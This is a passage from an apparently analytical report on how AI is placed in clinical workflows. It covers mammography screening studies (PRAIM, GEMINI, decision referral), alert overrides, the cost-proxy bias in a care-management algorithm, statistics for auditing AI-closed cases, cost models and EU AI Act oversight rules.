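In routine use, an AI handles cases from the full range of patients, and staff use it as they see fit. Researchers can study hundreds of thousands of cases this way, but they can't control who uses the AI and when, as they could in a trial.

The two designs also leave different records. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes *human-in-the-loop* systems, where staff review each AI output and decide what to do with it, from *human-on-the-loop* systems, where the AI acts first and staff check some of its actions later. Override produces evidence during ordinary work because each acceptance or rejection is a piece of data, although that evidence is hard to interpret. With rule-out, a hospital learns mainly from the cases it escalates or audits, so it gets very little evidence unless someone pays to collect it.

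### The German safety net

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The company Vara supplied the software and is also among the authors' affiliations. The software contains two separately tuned models. One is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible and tags about 60% of mammograms "normal". The other is tuned to raise few false alarms and triggers the safety net on about 1.5%. The software does not classify the remaining mammograms, nearly 40% of the total.

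Radiologists read 260,739 women's mammograms with the software. The safety net worked through them as follows:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| The software scored the mammogram as highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had called it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed her assessment | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

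There was one cancer for every 11 alerts. About 38% of the women recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with 14% of all women recalled in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net mammograms, so the alerts took little time relative to the number of cancers detected.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that is true only if the other radiologist had also called the mammogram normal, since either reader can send a case to the consensus conference. Of the 204, 61 were in situ cancers, some of which may have been overdiagnosed.

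### When radiologists choose the cases

Radiologists in PRAIM chose which software to use for each mammogram, so assignment to the AI was not random. The "normal" tag sometimes influenced their choice. Some radiologists read the mammograms tagged "normal" in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest.

They had practical reasons. Zooming in on all four images at once helps with a suspicious case, but Vara's viewer could not do this for part of the study. Annotations also transferred badly between programs, which was a nuisance at consensus conferences if colleagues had used a different program.

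This habit left the control group with more than its share of difficult mammograms. The software rated 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group as normal, but only 53.3% in the control group. Because cancer was more common among the mammograms read without AI, a simple comparison was biased against AI. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it, a difference of about 8%. After adjustment, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6% (uncertainty range 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

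Eisemann and colleagues used *overlap weighting* for the adjustment, which more than doubled the apparent benefit. They first estimated the probability that a given set of radiologists would use the AI viewer for a mammogram with a given tag. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the viewer.

Suppose two radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 mammograms tagged normal. Each of those 90 counts as 0.1 of a mammogram, and each of the 10 they read without AI counts as 0.9. Each group then totals 9, so the comparison is balanced. Radiologists who always or never used the AI contribute almost nothing to the comparison.

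The method assumes that among mammograms with the same tag and the same radiologists, the choice of viewer was unrelated to whether the woman had cancer. That may not be exactly true. For example, a radiologist who saw an obvious tumour on an untagged mammogram and switched to her old viewer to annotate it would still bias the comparison against the AI. The researchers tested for leftover bias by running the same analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should have shown no difference in detection. The difference was 0.8%, but the range was wide, from about −10% to 12%.

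The safety net's 204 cancers provide a rough check on the adjusted gain without any weighting. They amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, not far from the adjusted figure of 1.0, so the gain is probably real. Its value to patients is less certain, because about 0.6 of the extra cancers per 1,000 women were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers was about 0.4 per 1,000, and its uncertainty range included zero.

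### The mammograms tagged normal

Eisemann and colleagues also used PRAIM to estimate the effect of rule-out, in which nobody reads the mammograms that the AI tags as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the control group. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything.

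On these figures, closing the cases tagged normal would seem to miss few cancers. In the AI group, the programme recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is one cancer for every 95 recalls, compared with one for every seven in the group as a whole.

However, those 20 cancers were found in readings where at least one radiologist used the viewer that displayed the tag. The software also scored the control group's mammograms, but radiologists didn't see the results. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 control-group mammograms that the software classified as normal, or about one in 4,300, compared with one in 7,700 in the AI group.

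With so few cancers, a gap of this size is near the limit of what chance would produce, and the two groups of women differed. If the tag had made radiologists less careful about recalling women, they would probably also have recalled fewer, but they recalled about 1.2% of these women with the tag and 1.1% without it. So automation bias is only one possible explanation. A programme considering rule-out should probably still plan for the higher rate, and for some further cancers that neither group of radiologists saw.

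### Alerts that clinicians reject

Radiologists in PRAIM rejected about 52% of the safety net's alerts. Hospitals have dealt with overrides for much longer in prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. Most of this software follows fixed rules rather than using AI. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with average override rates between 46% and 96%. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

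Those ranges are wide because an override rate mixes up the quality of the alerts with the behaviour of the people receiving them. Let *q* be the share of alerts that are right. As in the earlier models, *d* is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject, and *w* is the share of right ones that they reject. Then:

> override rate = (1 − q)d + qw

Two hospitals can have the same override rate but dismiss very different numbers of useful warnings. In one hypothetical hospital, only 5% of alerts are right, and doctors reject 94% of the wrong ones and 14% of the right ones. In another, half the alerts are right, but exhausted doctors dismiss 90% of all alerts, right or wrong. Both hospitals record an override rate of 90%, but in every 1,000 alerts, doctors dismiss 7 useful warnings in the first hospital and 450 in the second.

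Clinicians who have dismissed dozens of pointless alerts in a day are likely to give the next one less thought, and better predictions may not be enough to fix this. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, cites research by McDonald and colleagues in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more emotional exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. Modi adds that AI tools often send more alerts than older rule-based ones because they keep recalculating each patient's risk. A clinician may then have to check the underlying data, acknowledge the alert and record whether she agrees, even if she had already reached the same conclusion.

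A low override rate can mislead too. According to Modi, some organisations track overrides, and clinicians there feel they must explain themselves more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it. If overrides fall from 60% to 30% after tracking begins, the alerts may have improved, or clinicians may be accepting alerts they disagree with. A hospital can find out only by reviewing a sample of alerts, including accepted ones, and judging whether the clinician was right to accept or override each one.

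Sepsis alerts can also be mostly false alarms. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used program from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. At the alert threshold they examined, the program would have flagged 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 843 of the flagged stays (12%), so a nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right in about seven of every eight.

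The program also gave no warning in 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67%. A log of overrides would not include these misses, because staff had no alert to reject. The figures come from one US health system and an older version of the program, which Epic has since revised. But any hospital that judges an alert only by how staff respond to it will overlook missed cases like these.

### Nurses who keep the final decision

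AI has had more encouraging results in emergency department triage. In many US hospitals, a nurse gives each arriving patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Taylor and colleagues studied a program that recommends a level to the nurse, who makes the final decision. The program is not a large language model, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?*, a news article about the study.

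Although this is called triage, the AI follows the override design. It recommends an urgency level, which the nurse can accept or change, and her decision sets the order in which doctors see patients. If she accepts a level that is too low, the patient still sees a doctor, but later.

The study compared 83,404 visits to three departments before they adopted the program with 91,244 visits afterwards, according to a summary by iatroX, a medical information company. Of the patients who turned out to need critical care, nurses placed 78.8% in level 1 or 2 before the change and 83.1% after it, so the share they underrated fell by about a fifth. Patients also spent less time in the department.

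A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in staffing or a different mix of patients. Nurses would also catch more critically ill patients if they rated more patients urgent, but everyone else would then wait longer while the urgent cases were seen. The improvement is convincing only if the share of all patients rated urgent stayed about the same. An average also doesn't show how often nurses rejected a correct recommendation or accepted a wrong one.

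Commercial interests are also worth considering in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates the economics of a triage system called TriageGO. Taylor is a co-author, and three other co-authors list Danaher Diagnostics as their employer.

Timing may be one reason for the difference from sepsis alerts. A triage nurse has to choose a level for every patient anyway, so the recommendation arrives when she needs it and doesn't interrupt another task. Local preparation may also matter. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 18 studies and reported smoother introductions and greater trust where teams had involved frontline staff. Only five of the studies used a formal framework to plan the introduction.

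### A score that measured the wrong thing

An AI can predict its target accurately and still treat a group of patients unfairly if the target is a poor one. The best-known example is a program that US health systems used to choose patients for *care management*, which gives people with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) examines this program and the Epic sepsis program as documented cases of clinical AI that went wrong.

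The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for need because sick people use more care, and it is convenient because insurers already record it. But people who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick people who get it easily. In the US, less money was being spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients.

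Suppose two patients have the same four chronic diseases. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get time off work for appointments, and his costs $7,000. An algorithm predicts both figures perfectly. If a programme offers help to everyone with predicted costs above $9,000, only the first patient gets it, although the second may need it more.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared Black and White patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

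Clinicians had some power to correct the program. It automatically identified the highest-scoring patients for care management and referred a larger group below them to their own doctors, who could decide whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' decisions corrected only a small part of the bias.

A doctor might notice that one of her patients deserved help and override the score to enrol him, but that would fix only his case. To discover the bias, she would have needed the scores and medical records of thousands of patients, most of them other doctors' patients, sorted by race. Patients with lower scores also never came up for a decision.

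An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem too, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were, which the program had not been trained to predict. Anyone who audits a triage system also has to choose what to measure, and checking the AI only against its own target can miss this kind of problem.

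### Skin lesions that no dermatologist sees

Some parts of England's National Health Service (NHS) now use an AI program called DERM, made by Skin Analytics, to assess suspicious moles. After a family doctor makes an urgent referral, staff photograph the mole through a magnifying lens and DERM classifies the images. If it classifies the mole as harmless, the service can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the images.

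The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, gave DERM a conditional recommendation in 2025. Services may use it while they gather more evidence, provided it has the necessary regulatory approvals. The evidence NICE wants includes data on how well the program works on black and brown skin.

A patient discharged after an AI assesses a mole can watch it and return if it changes, whereas a woman whose mammogram the AI rules out can't see a small tumour herself. Being able to watch the mole helps only if the service tells patients what to look for and they don't take the AI's verdict as a reason to stop looking.

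Developers and hospitals often describe the safety of such a system by its *negative predictive value*, the share of people cleared by the AI who don't have the disease. At 99.8%, a service that discharges 5,000 people a year would send home 10 people with cancer. The figure also depends on how common cancer is among the people referred. If 2% of them have cancer, discharging people at random would have a negative predictive value of 98%.

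The danger to patients also depends on which cancers the AI misses. Basal cell carcinoma usually grows slowly and rarely spreads, so a delay of some months may do little harm, but a delay in treating melanoma can be fatal. A single miss rate that combines the two is a poor measure of that danger, so a service should count missed cases of each separately.

Melanomas that the AI missed are hard to count. A patient with one may go back to her family doctor a year later and then go to a different hospital. If the original service counts only the patients who return to it, its record will look better than it should. To find the others, it would have to match its list of discharged patients against a cancer registry, which takes time, or have dermatologists re-examine a sample of the closed cases.

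### How to audit cases nobody reviewed

Suppose a service picks *n* closed cases at random, has specialists review them, and finds no missed cancers. The true miss rate may still be above zero, because the sample could have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no misses is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that probability at 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit:

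> upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Under the *rule of three*, if an audit of n cases finds no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. An audit of 300 cases with no misses is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 1%, or 10 per 1,000. That limit is too high to be useful in breast screening, where cancer itself occurs in fewer than 10 per 1,000 cases. To exclude a miss rate above 0.5 per 1,000, an auditor needs about 6,000 cases with no misses.

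If the sample contains misses, the limit rises:

| Misses found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Limit with 6,000 reviews | Reviews needed to exclude 0.5 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 0.50 per 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 0.79 per 1,000 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 1.05 per 1,000 | 12,600 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 1.29 per 1,000 | 15,500 |

A good system can easily fail an audit of the minimum size. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found cancer in about one in 4,300 mammograms that the software considered normal, which is well under 0.5 per 1,000. Even at that rate, a random sample of 6,000 such mammograms would have only about a one-in-four chance of containing no cancers. An auditor should therefore plan for more than 6,000 and fix the number in advance, because adding cases until the result looks good makes a bad system more likely to pass.

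The rule also assumes that reviewers catch every miss. If they catch only half, an audit that finds no misses has to be twice as large, about 12,000 cases. If they catch 74%, the sensitivity of ordinary double reading in MASAI, it has to include about 8,100. Reviewers would probably do worse than that on cancers an AI has scored as low risk, because many will be hard to see. Long-term follow-up through cancer registries catches some of the cancers they overlook.

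Reviewers' expectations could lower the catch rate further. A radiologist who knows the AI has cleared the cases she is reviewing has good reason to expect to find nothing. Mixing the audit cases, untagged, into her ordinary list would avoid this.

A national screening programme could review 6,000 closed mammograms with a modest amount of radiologist time. Radiologists in PRAIM took a mean of 39 seconds over each mammogram tagged normal, so reading 6,000 once would take about 65 hours. If the programme closed 60,000 mammograms a year, it would be checking a tenth of them. A small skin clinic that closes 2,000 cases a year would need three years to reach 6,000, even if it reviewed every case, and it would save no dermatologist time in the meantime.

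A clinic's software might change before its audit is large enough. Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months. Pooling results across versions hides a bad update among earlier good results, but restarting the audit after each update may mean that no version ever gets a large enough audit. Clinics using the same version could instead pool their samples if their patients and cameras were similar.

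A low overall miss rate can also hide a group for whom the AI works badly. If 5% of the sampled patients have dark skin, an audit of 6,000 cases that finds no misses includes only 300 of these patients, so the upper limit on the miss rate is 10 per 1,000 for them, compared with 0.5 per 1,000 overall. The auditor has to sample small groups more heavily to learn anything useful about them. Sampling more heavily near the threshold, where misses are probably more common, can also find errors sooner. In both cases, the auditor must then weight the results by each group's share of closed cases.

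### Monitoring after launch

Few hospitals seem to do anything this systematic. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal plan for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. The paper's title overstates this finding, because a hospital may monitor its software without mentioning it in a paper, and clinicians may still have been reviewing individual outputs. But clinicians who review outputs one at a time can miss a lot about whether the system as a whole still works, as the care-management program shows.

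*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, although changes in laboratory equipment, patients or record-keeping can make them less accurate. Hospitals that want to monitor their tools have little guidance. The review *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* found 39 sources on how to do it. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and only one was a guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure.

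Many products also enter use with little evidence behind them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Lunde found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the 1,357 devices, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions. Some of the others may have had trials that the search could not match to a product. Even so, routine use will be the first test of whether most of these devices benefit patients, provided that someone records the results.

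Outcomes take time to appear, so some monitoring has to rely on earlier signs. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) argues for monitoring radiology AI in real time. One simple check is to track the share of cases an AI puts in each category. If a program usually tags 57% of mammograms normal and the figure jumps to 70% the week after a site installs a new scanner, the site can return to full double reading that day, years before any interval cancers would show up. This check catches only faults that change those shares. The care-management program had used cost as its target from the start, so its scores could have looked stable from month to month.

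## Does the design matter more than the effect size?

Hospitals often choose an AI program because of a published result, such as 10% more cancers found or 44% fewer readings. That result may not hold if the hospital uses the program differently. The claim is that moving the same AI model to a different place in the workflow can change the size of its effect, reverse its direction, or produce a different kind of effect, such as time saved instead of cancers found. If this is right, an effect size measured in one workflow is a poor guide to the same model's effect in another.

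Testing the claim requires a study that uses one model in several workflows with the same patients. MASAI and AITIC each compared a single AI workflow with double reading, so they can't test it.

### One program in 17 workflows

GEMINI, the Scottish study by de Vries and colleagues, comes closest. In 2023 the researchers ran a program called Mia on the mammograms of 10,889 women in the Grampian region and assessed 17 ways of using it, all specified in advance. Every woman had ordinary double reading, and the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result.

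Only one of the 17 workflows ran live. In that workflow, if double reading had cleared a woman but the AI flagged her, two or three senior readers looked at her images again, this time with the AI's marks, and could recall her. The researchers worked out the results of the other workflows afterwards, wholly or partly from the readers' recorded opinions and the AI's recorded output.

Mia's maker supplies several thresholds. Of the four in the study, setting 1 flags the fewest women and setting 4 the most. The main results, compared with double reading, were as follows:

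| Workflow | Live or modelled | Threshold | Readings | Recalls | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra read of women the AI flags | Live | Setting 2 | +6% | +11.3% | 11 more |
| Extra read of women the AI flags | Modelled | Setting 1 | +4% | +9.3% | 10 more |
| AI replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | Modelled | Setting 1 | −44% | −5.8% | 1 fewer |
| "Triage negatives": AI replaces the second reader only if both clear the woman | Modelled | Setting 3 | −37% | −12.2% | Same |
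| "Triage negatives" plus the live extra read | Part modelled, part live | Settings 3 and 2 | −31% | −0.8% | 11 more |

The same program therefore raised the workload in one role and cut it by more than a third in another. The increase would have been 6% if one senior reader had looked at each flagged case, but in practice two or three did, so it was about 12% to 18%.

Those senior readers recalled 55 of the 1,345 women the AI had flagged and cleared the rest. In just over half of the cases they cleared, the mammograms showed no notable change from earlier ones, which Mia doesn't take into account. Some of these overrides may still prove wrong, because the study came out before three-year results on interval cancers were available.

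Much of the difference between the rows follows from the rules of each workflow. The extra read happens after the radiologists have cleared a woman, so it can only add recalls and detected cancers. Under "triage negatives", the AI can only remove the second reading for a woman the first reader has cleared. As modelled, this can only remove recalls, and it can't find a cancer that double reading missed. The quality of the AI and the choice of threshold could change the size of these effects but not their direction.

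Part of the claim is therefore a matter of logic, but a single figure can easily mislead. The combined workflow in the last row has almost the same recall rate as double reading, but it chooses which women to recall better. The published rates imply that double reading recalled about 485 women. "Triage negatives" would have spared about 59 of them, none of whom had cancer, while the extra read recalled 55 others, 11 of whom had cancer.

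Eleven cancers is a small number, and four of them were in situ. Mia couldn't read about 10% of the mammograms. If those women had ordinary double reading, the 37% saving would shrink to about 33%. Some of the study's authors were affiliated with Mia's maker, although NHS and university researchers did the analysis in a workspace that the company could not access.

### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

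Decision referral is an older and in some ways more striking example. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022), funded by Vara, tested one model in two roles on 82,851 past mammograms from two German sites that had supplied no training data.

When the model decided every case, its sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than the average single radiologist's, and its specificity was 2.0 points lower. In decision referral, the model decided only the cases with very low or very high scores, and a radiologist decided the rest without seeing its output. Sensitivity was then 2.6 points higher than that of the radiologist working alone, and specificity was 1.0 point higher. The model correctly decided 63% of the mammograms.

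The same model therefore did worse than a radiologist in one role and improved on her results in the other. The second role worked better because the model no longer decided the cases in the middle of its range, where it was least accurate. However, the researchers counted only cancers that double reading had found, so the test can't show whether either role would have reduced interval cancers.

A score near the threshold is one sign that a model may be wrong, but a model can also give a confident score for a poor reason. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues in which a model estimated both the probability of cancer in each mammogram and how uncertain that probability was. If the model was certain, it cleared or recalled the woman on its own. Otherwise,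 two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

The measure that worked best was the *entropy* of the model's average probability for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no prediction with probability p, entropy is

> −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 50% and about 0.14 when p is 2%, so a low value means the model leans strongly one way.

The researchers chose their thresholds on half of a set of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half. The AI's results counted as certain for 38% of the examinations. Letting the AI decide those examinations gave an overall recall rate of 23.6 per 1,000, compared with 23.9 for double reading, and a detection rate of 6.6, compared with 6.7. The AI missed one cancer that double reading had found, an in situ cancer classed as certain with an entropy of 0.57.

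This model was also weaker than radiologists when it worked alone. According to AJMC's *AI-assisted mammogram readings reduce radiologist workload, maintain performance*, a news report on the study, it detected 61.6% of cancers at the specificity of double reading, compared with 72.3% for double reading. The hybrid workflow performed about as well as double reading because the model was much better at ranking the cases it was certain about. But 19% of the workflow's recalls came from the AI alone. Verboom suggested that radiologists could review those too, which would slightly reduce the workload saving.

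Some similar evidence comes from outside breast screening. *AI enhanced diagnostic accuracy and workload reduction in hepatocellular carcinoma screening* simulated four ways of combining AI with radiologists in ultrasound screening for liver cancer. The best one cut the workload by 54.5% with non-inferior sensitivity and better specificity. Unlike in rule-out, radiologists checked the examinations that the AI had cleared.

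### What each workflow costs

Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, compared the costs of three ways to read mammograms in the US, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. A radiologist can read everything, an AI can decide everything, or the AI can close cases below a threshold and send the rest to the radiologist. They call the last option *delegation*, a form of rule-out.

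For a radiologist working alone, the expected cost per woman is

> reading fee + (chance of recall × cost of follow-up) + (chance of a missed cancer × cost of a legal claim)

In the study, a reading cost $167, follow-up cost between $1,224 and $2,612, and a claim cost at least $756,156. The radiologist detected 86% of cancers and recalled 9.5% of healthy women. With follow-up costs in the middle of the range and cancer in 1.27 women per 1,000, the formula gives about $167 for the reading, $184 for follow-up and $138 for claims, or $489 in total. Under delegation, the organisation pays for the AI on every mammogram and for the radiologist only on those above the threshold, but it also takes on the cost of any cancers in the cases the AI closes.

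On these figures, closing a healthy woman's case saves about $349, which is the reading fee plus the average cost of false alarms. Closing a case with cancer costs about $645,000, after allowing for the cancers that the radiologist would have missed. Closing a group of cases is therefore worthwhile if fewer than about one in 1,850 has cancer. In the Córdoba trial, the AI closed one known cancer for every 5,400 ordinary mammograms and one for every 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations. By this US threshold, rule-out with the same program would be worthwhile for ordinary mammograms but not for tomosynthesis.

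Ahsen and colleagues tested the three options with 18 algorithms from a competition, none of which had beaten radiologists. When AI cost about $6 a mammogram and claim costs were lower, delegation with the best algorithm cost $344 per woman, 31% less than the $498 for a radiologist alone. When AI cost about $43 and claim costs were higher, the saving was 17.5%.

The cheapest option depended on how accurate the AI and the radiologist were. With a good radiologist, the radiologist alone was cheapest if the AI was weak, delegation if it was moderately accurate, and AI alone if it was very accurate. If the disease is rare and the radiologist less accurate, the cheapest option can switch directly from the radiologist alone to AI alone as the AI improves, without delegation ever being cheapest. Cheaper AI made delegation worthwhile in more situations, while a stricter legal standard for AI than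 for doctors would favour keeping the radiologist.

The $167 fee comes from Medicare's payment for a screening mammogram. If that payment also covers taking the images, the model overstates what an AI could save. The claim costs are average compensation payments, apparently not reduced to account for missed cancers that never lead to a claim. The model also counts harm to the woman only as a legal cost to the organisation.

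In British screening, changing the AI's role can turn a saving into an extra cost. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* modelled three roles for AI in the UK programme. Replacing both readers saved £160 per woman over her lifetime, replacing one saved £31, and adding the AI as a third reader cost an extra £73. The third-reader role also gave the largest health gain, but this was only about two hours of full health per woman, or 0.00023 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). At that rate, each QALY costs £317,000, compared with the study's limit of £20,000 for good value.

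Even when everyone agrees on the effects, the best design can depend on how much a health system will pay. In *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, AI-assisted reading was better value if the payer would spend up to about 30,000 Singapore dollars per QALY. Above about 35,000 to 40,000, AI alone became more attractive because it found more cancers.

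### How much is due to the threshold

The rows in the GEMINI table differ in threshold as well as design, so the threshold could explain some of the difference in their results. But two of the modelled workflows used the same model and threshold (setting 1) on the same women, so the threshold can't explain the difference between those two. The extra read raised readings by 4% and recalls by 9.3%, while replacing the second reader lowered readings by 44% and recalls by 5.8%.

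Changing the threshold can't explain the decision-referral result either. When a single threshold decides every case, moving it can't improve both sensitivity and specificity. The model alone was below the radiologist on both measures, so no other threshold could have matched her on both. In decision referral, eight of the 16 threshold pairs the researchers tested improved both measures.

Within one design, though, the threshold can matter a great deal. Across those 16 pairs, the change in sensitivity ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 6.1, and specificity also rose or fell depending on the pair. Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, scored 99,489 past Norwegian examinations from 1 to 10. Their counts show what rule-out would have done at different thresholds:

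| Scores closed without a reader | Examinations closed | Screen-detected cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 55.4% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) |
| 1 to 7 | 70.8% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) |
| 1 to 9 | 89.5% | 71 of 688 (10.3%) |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 misses six more cancers, and raising it from 7 to 9 misses another 50. An earlier Norwegian analysis, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, found a similar pattern in recalls. Double reading recalled 3.2% of women. Closing cases scored 1 to 5 would have lowered this to 2.6%, and closing those scored 1 to 9, to 1.2%.

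*Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* modelled changes to the threshold and the design separately, and the design change had the larger effect on cost. Limiting double reading to cases scored 10, instead of 8 to 10, saved €5,394 in screening costs. Having the AI alone read cases scored 0 to 7, and one radiologist read the rest, saved €29,376, but the health gain fell by about half, from 10.8 QALYs to 5.2.

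A published threshold may also flag a different share of cases in use. At setting 2, Mia flagged 14.6% of women during GEMINI, compared with 13.0% in older data from the same Scottish site. Its maker had recommended recalibrating it first, but the researchers didn't have time. An effect size therefore depends on how a programme sets and maintains the threshold, as well as on the model and the design.

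### When the model is weak

Rule-out is safe only with a good model, while an extra read is safe even with a poor one. If an AI whose scores had no relation to cancer closed 55% of mammograms, it would miss about 55% of the cancers, instead of the 2.2% in the Norwegian data. The same AI used for an extra read would waste the senior readers' time and lead to some needless recalls, but double reading would still find the same cancers.

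The 18 competition algorithms show that the model can matter a lot within a single design. When AI and claims were expensive, delegation was the cheapest option only for the best four. With any of the other 14, the organisation would have done better to keep the radiologist and not use AI. This counts against any general claim that design matters more than the model.

The models in the German and Dutch studies were both worse than radiologists overall, but each worked well in a design that gave it only some of the cases. This suggests that before adopting rule-out, a programme should check how often the AI is wrong about the cases it would close, rather than its average accuracy.

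It also helps if people do better where the AI does worse, but they don't always. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. The mathematical part of the cost model is based on the assumption that the AI's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's among women with cancer, and also among those without it. The test on the competition data does not rely on that assumption.

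### When radiologists read a different mix of cases

Most of these comparisons reuse decisions that radiologists made under ordinary double reading, and they assume that the radiologists would decide the same way in the new workflow. But first readers in GEMINI and ScreenTrustCAD knew that a colleague would also read every mammogram. Under "triage negatives", GEMINI's first readers would often lose that backup, and if they recalled more women as a result, the 12.2% fall in recalls would shrink.

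The decision-referral simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every alert from the safety net. When Eisemann and colleagues later studied a version of that system in live screening, radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts. Some rejections were surely right, but others might have led radiologists to miss cancers that the simulation would have counted as found.

*How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* points out that removing half of the readings could save less than half of the reading time, because low-risk mammograms may be quicker to read. Screen reading is also a small part of radiologists' work. In Norway, replacing one of the two readers with AI would save the work of 3.3 full-time radiologists nationally, or about 4.5% of the total workload of radiologists at the breast centres.

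More recalls could cancel that saving. The Norwegian study estimated that a reading takes one minute and a recall takes an hour. Replacing one reader saves a minute per woman, so the saving disappears if one more woman in 60 is recalled, which would raise the Norwegian recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9%. By the same estimates, the 1,345 extra readings in GEMINI would take one person about 22 hours and the 55 recalls would take 55 hours, so workload figures that count only readings leave out most of the time.

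### A trial that could settle it

A direct test would use one AI model and randomly assign screening sites to either override or triage. Two radiologists would read every mammogram at override sites, while one or two would do so at triage sites, depending on the AI's score. Radiologists at all the sites would see the same score and marks. Randomizing sites would require more women than randomizing individuals, but radiologists who switch between the two designs from one session to the next, as in MASAI, may carry habits from one into the other.

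Both groups would need the same threshold policy, fixed before the trial, including a rule for resetting the threshold after a scanner or software change. The main outcomes would be interval cancers, advanced cancers found in the next round, and the hours radiologists spent on reading, consensus meetings and recalls.

The researchers would also have to look for misses in both groups by checking cancer registries and auditing the mammograms that only one radiologist had seen. They could count the women who turned out to have cancer after radiologists overruled their high scores. Without these checks, triage might look safer than override because fewer people had looked for its mistakes.

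*The Screening Tomosynthesis Trial with Advanced Reader Methods (STREAM)* describes a plan with one of these features. The researchers will compare several commercial programs, choose one, and use it to test different reading strategies.

A trial with one model could show how much the design matters. To show that it matters more than the model, researchers would need to test a second model in both designs and see whether switching designs changed the number of interval cancers more than switching models did.

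## What regulators require of each design

Regulators rarely use the words "override" and "triage", but most of their rules assume one design or the other. A rule that lets clinicians reject an output assumes that someone sees it. If a programme applies such a rule to an AI that closes cases, it can formally comply even though nobody can find the AI's errors.

### Article 14 when nobody opened the case

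The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including human oversight under Article 14. The current text of the article, which the European Commission publishes online, lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. The *provider*, usually the company that makes the system, must make these possible through either built-in features or measures for the *deployer*, such as a hospital, to carry out.

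The duties look quite different in a screening programme where an AI closes half of the 10,000 mammograms each month and two radiologists read the rest.

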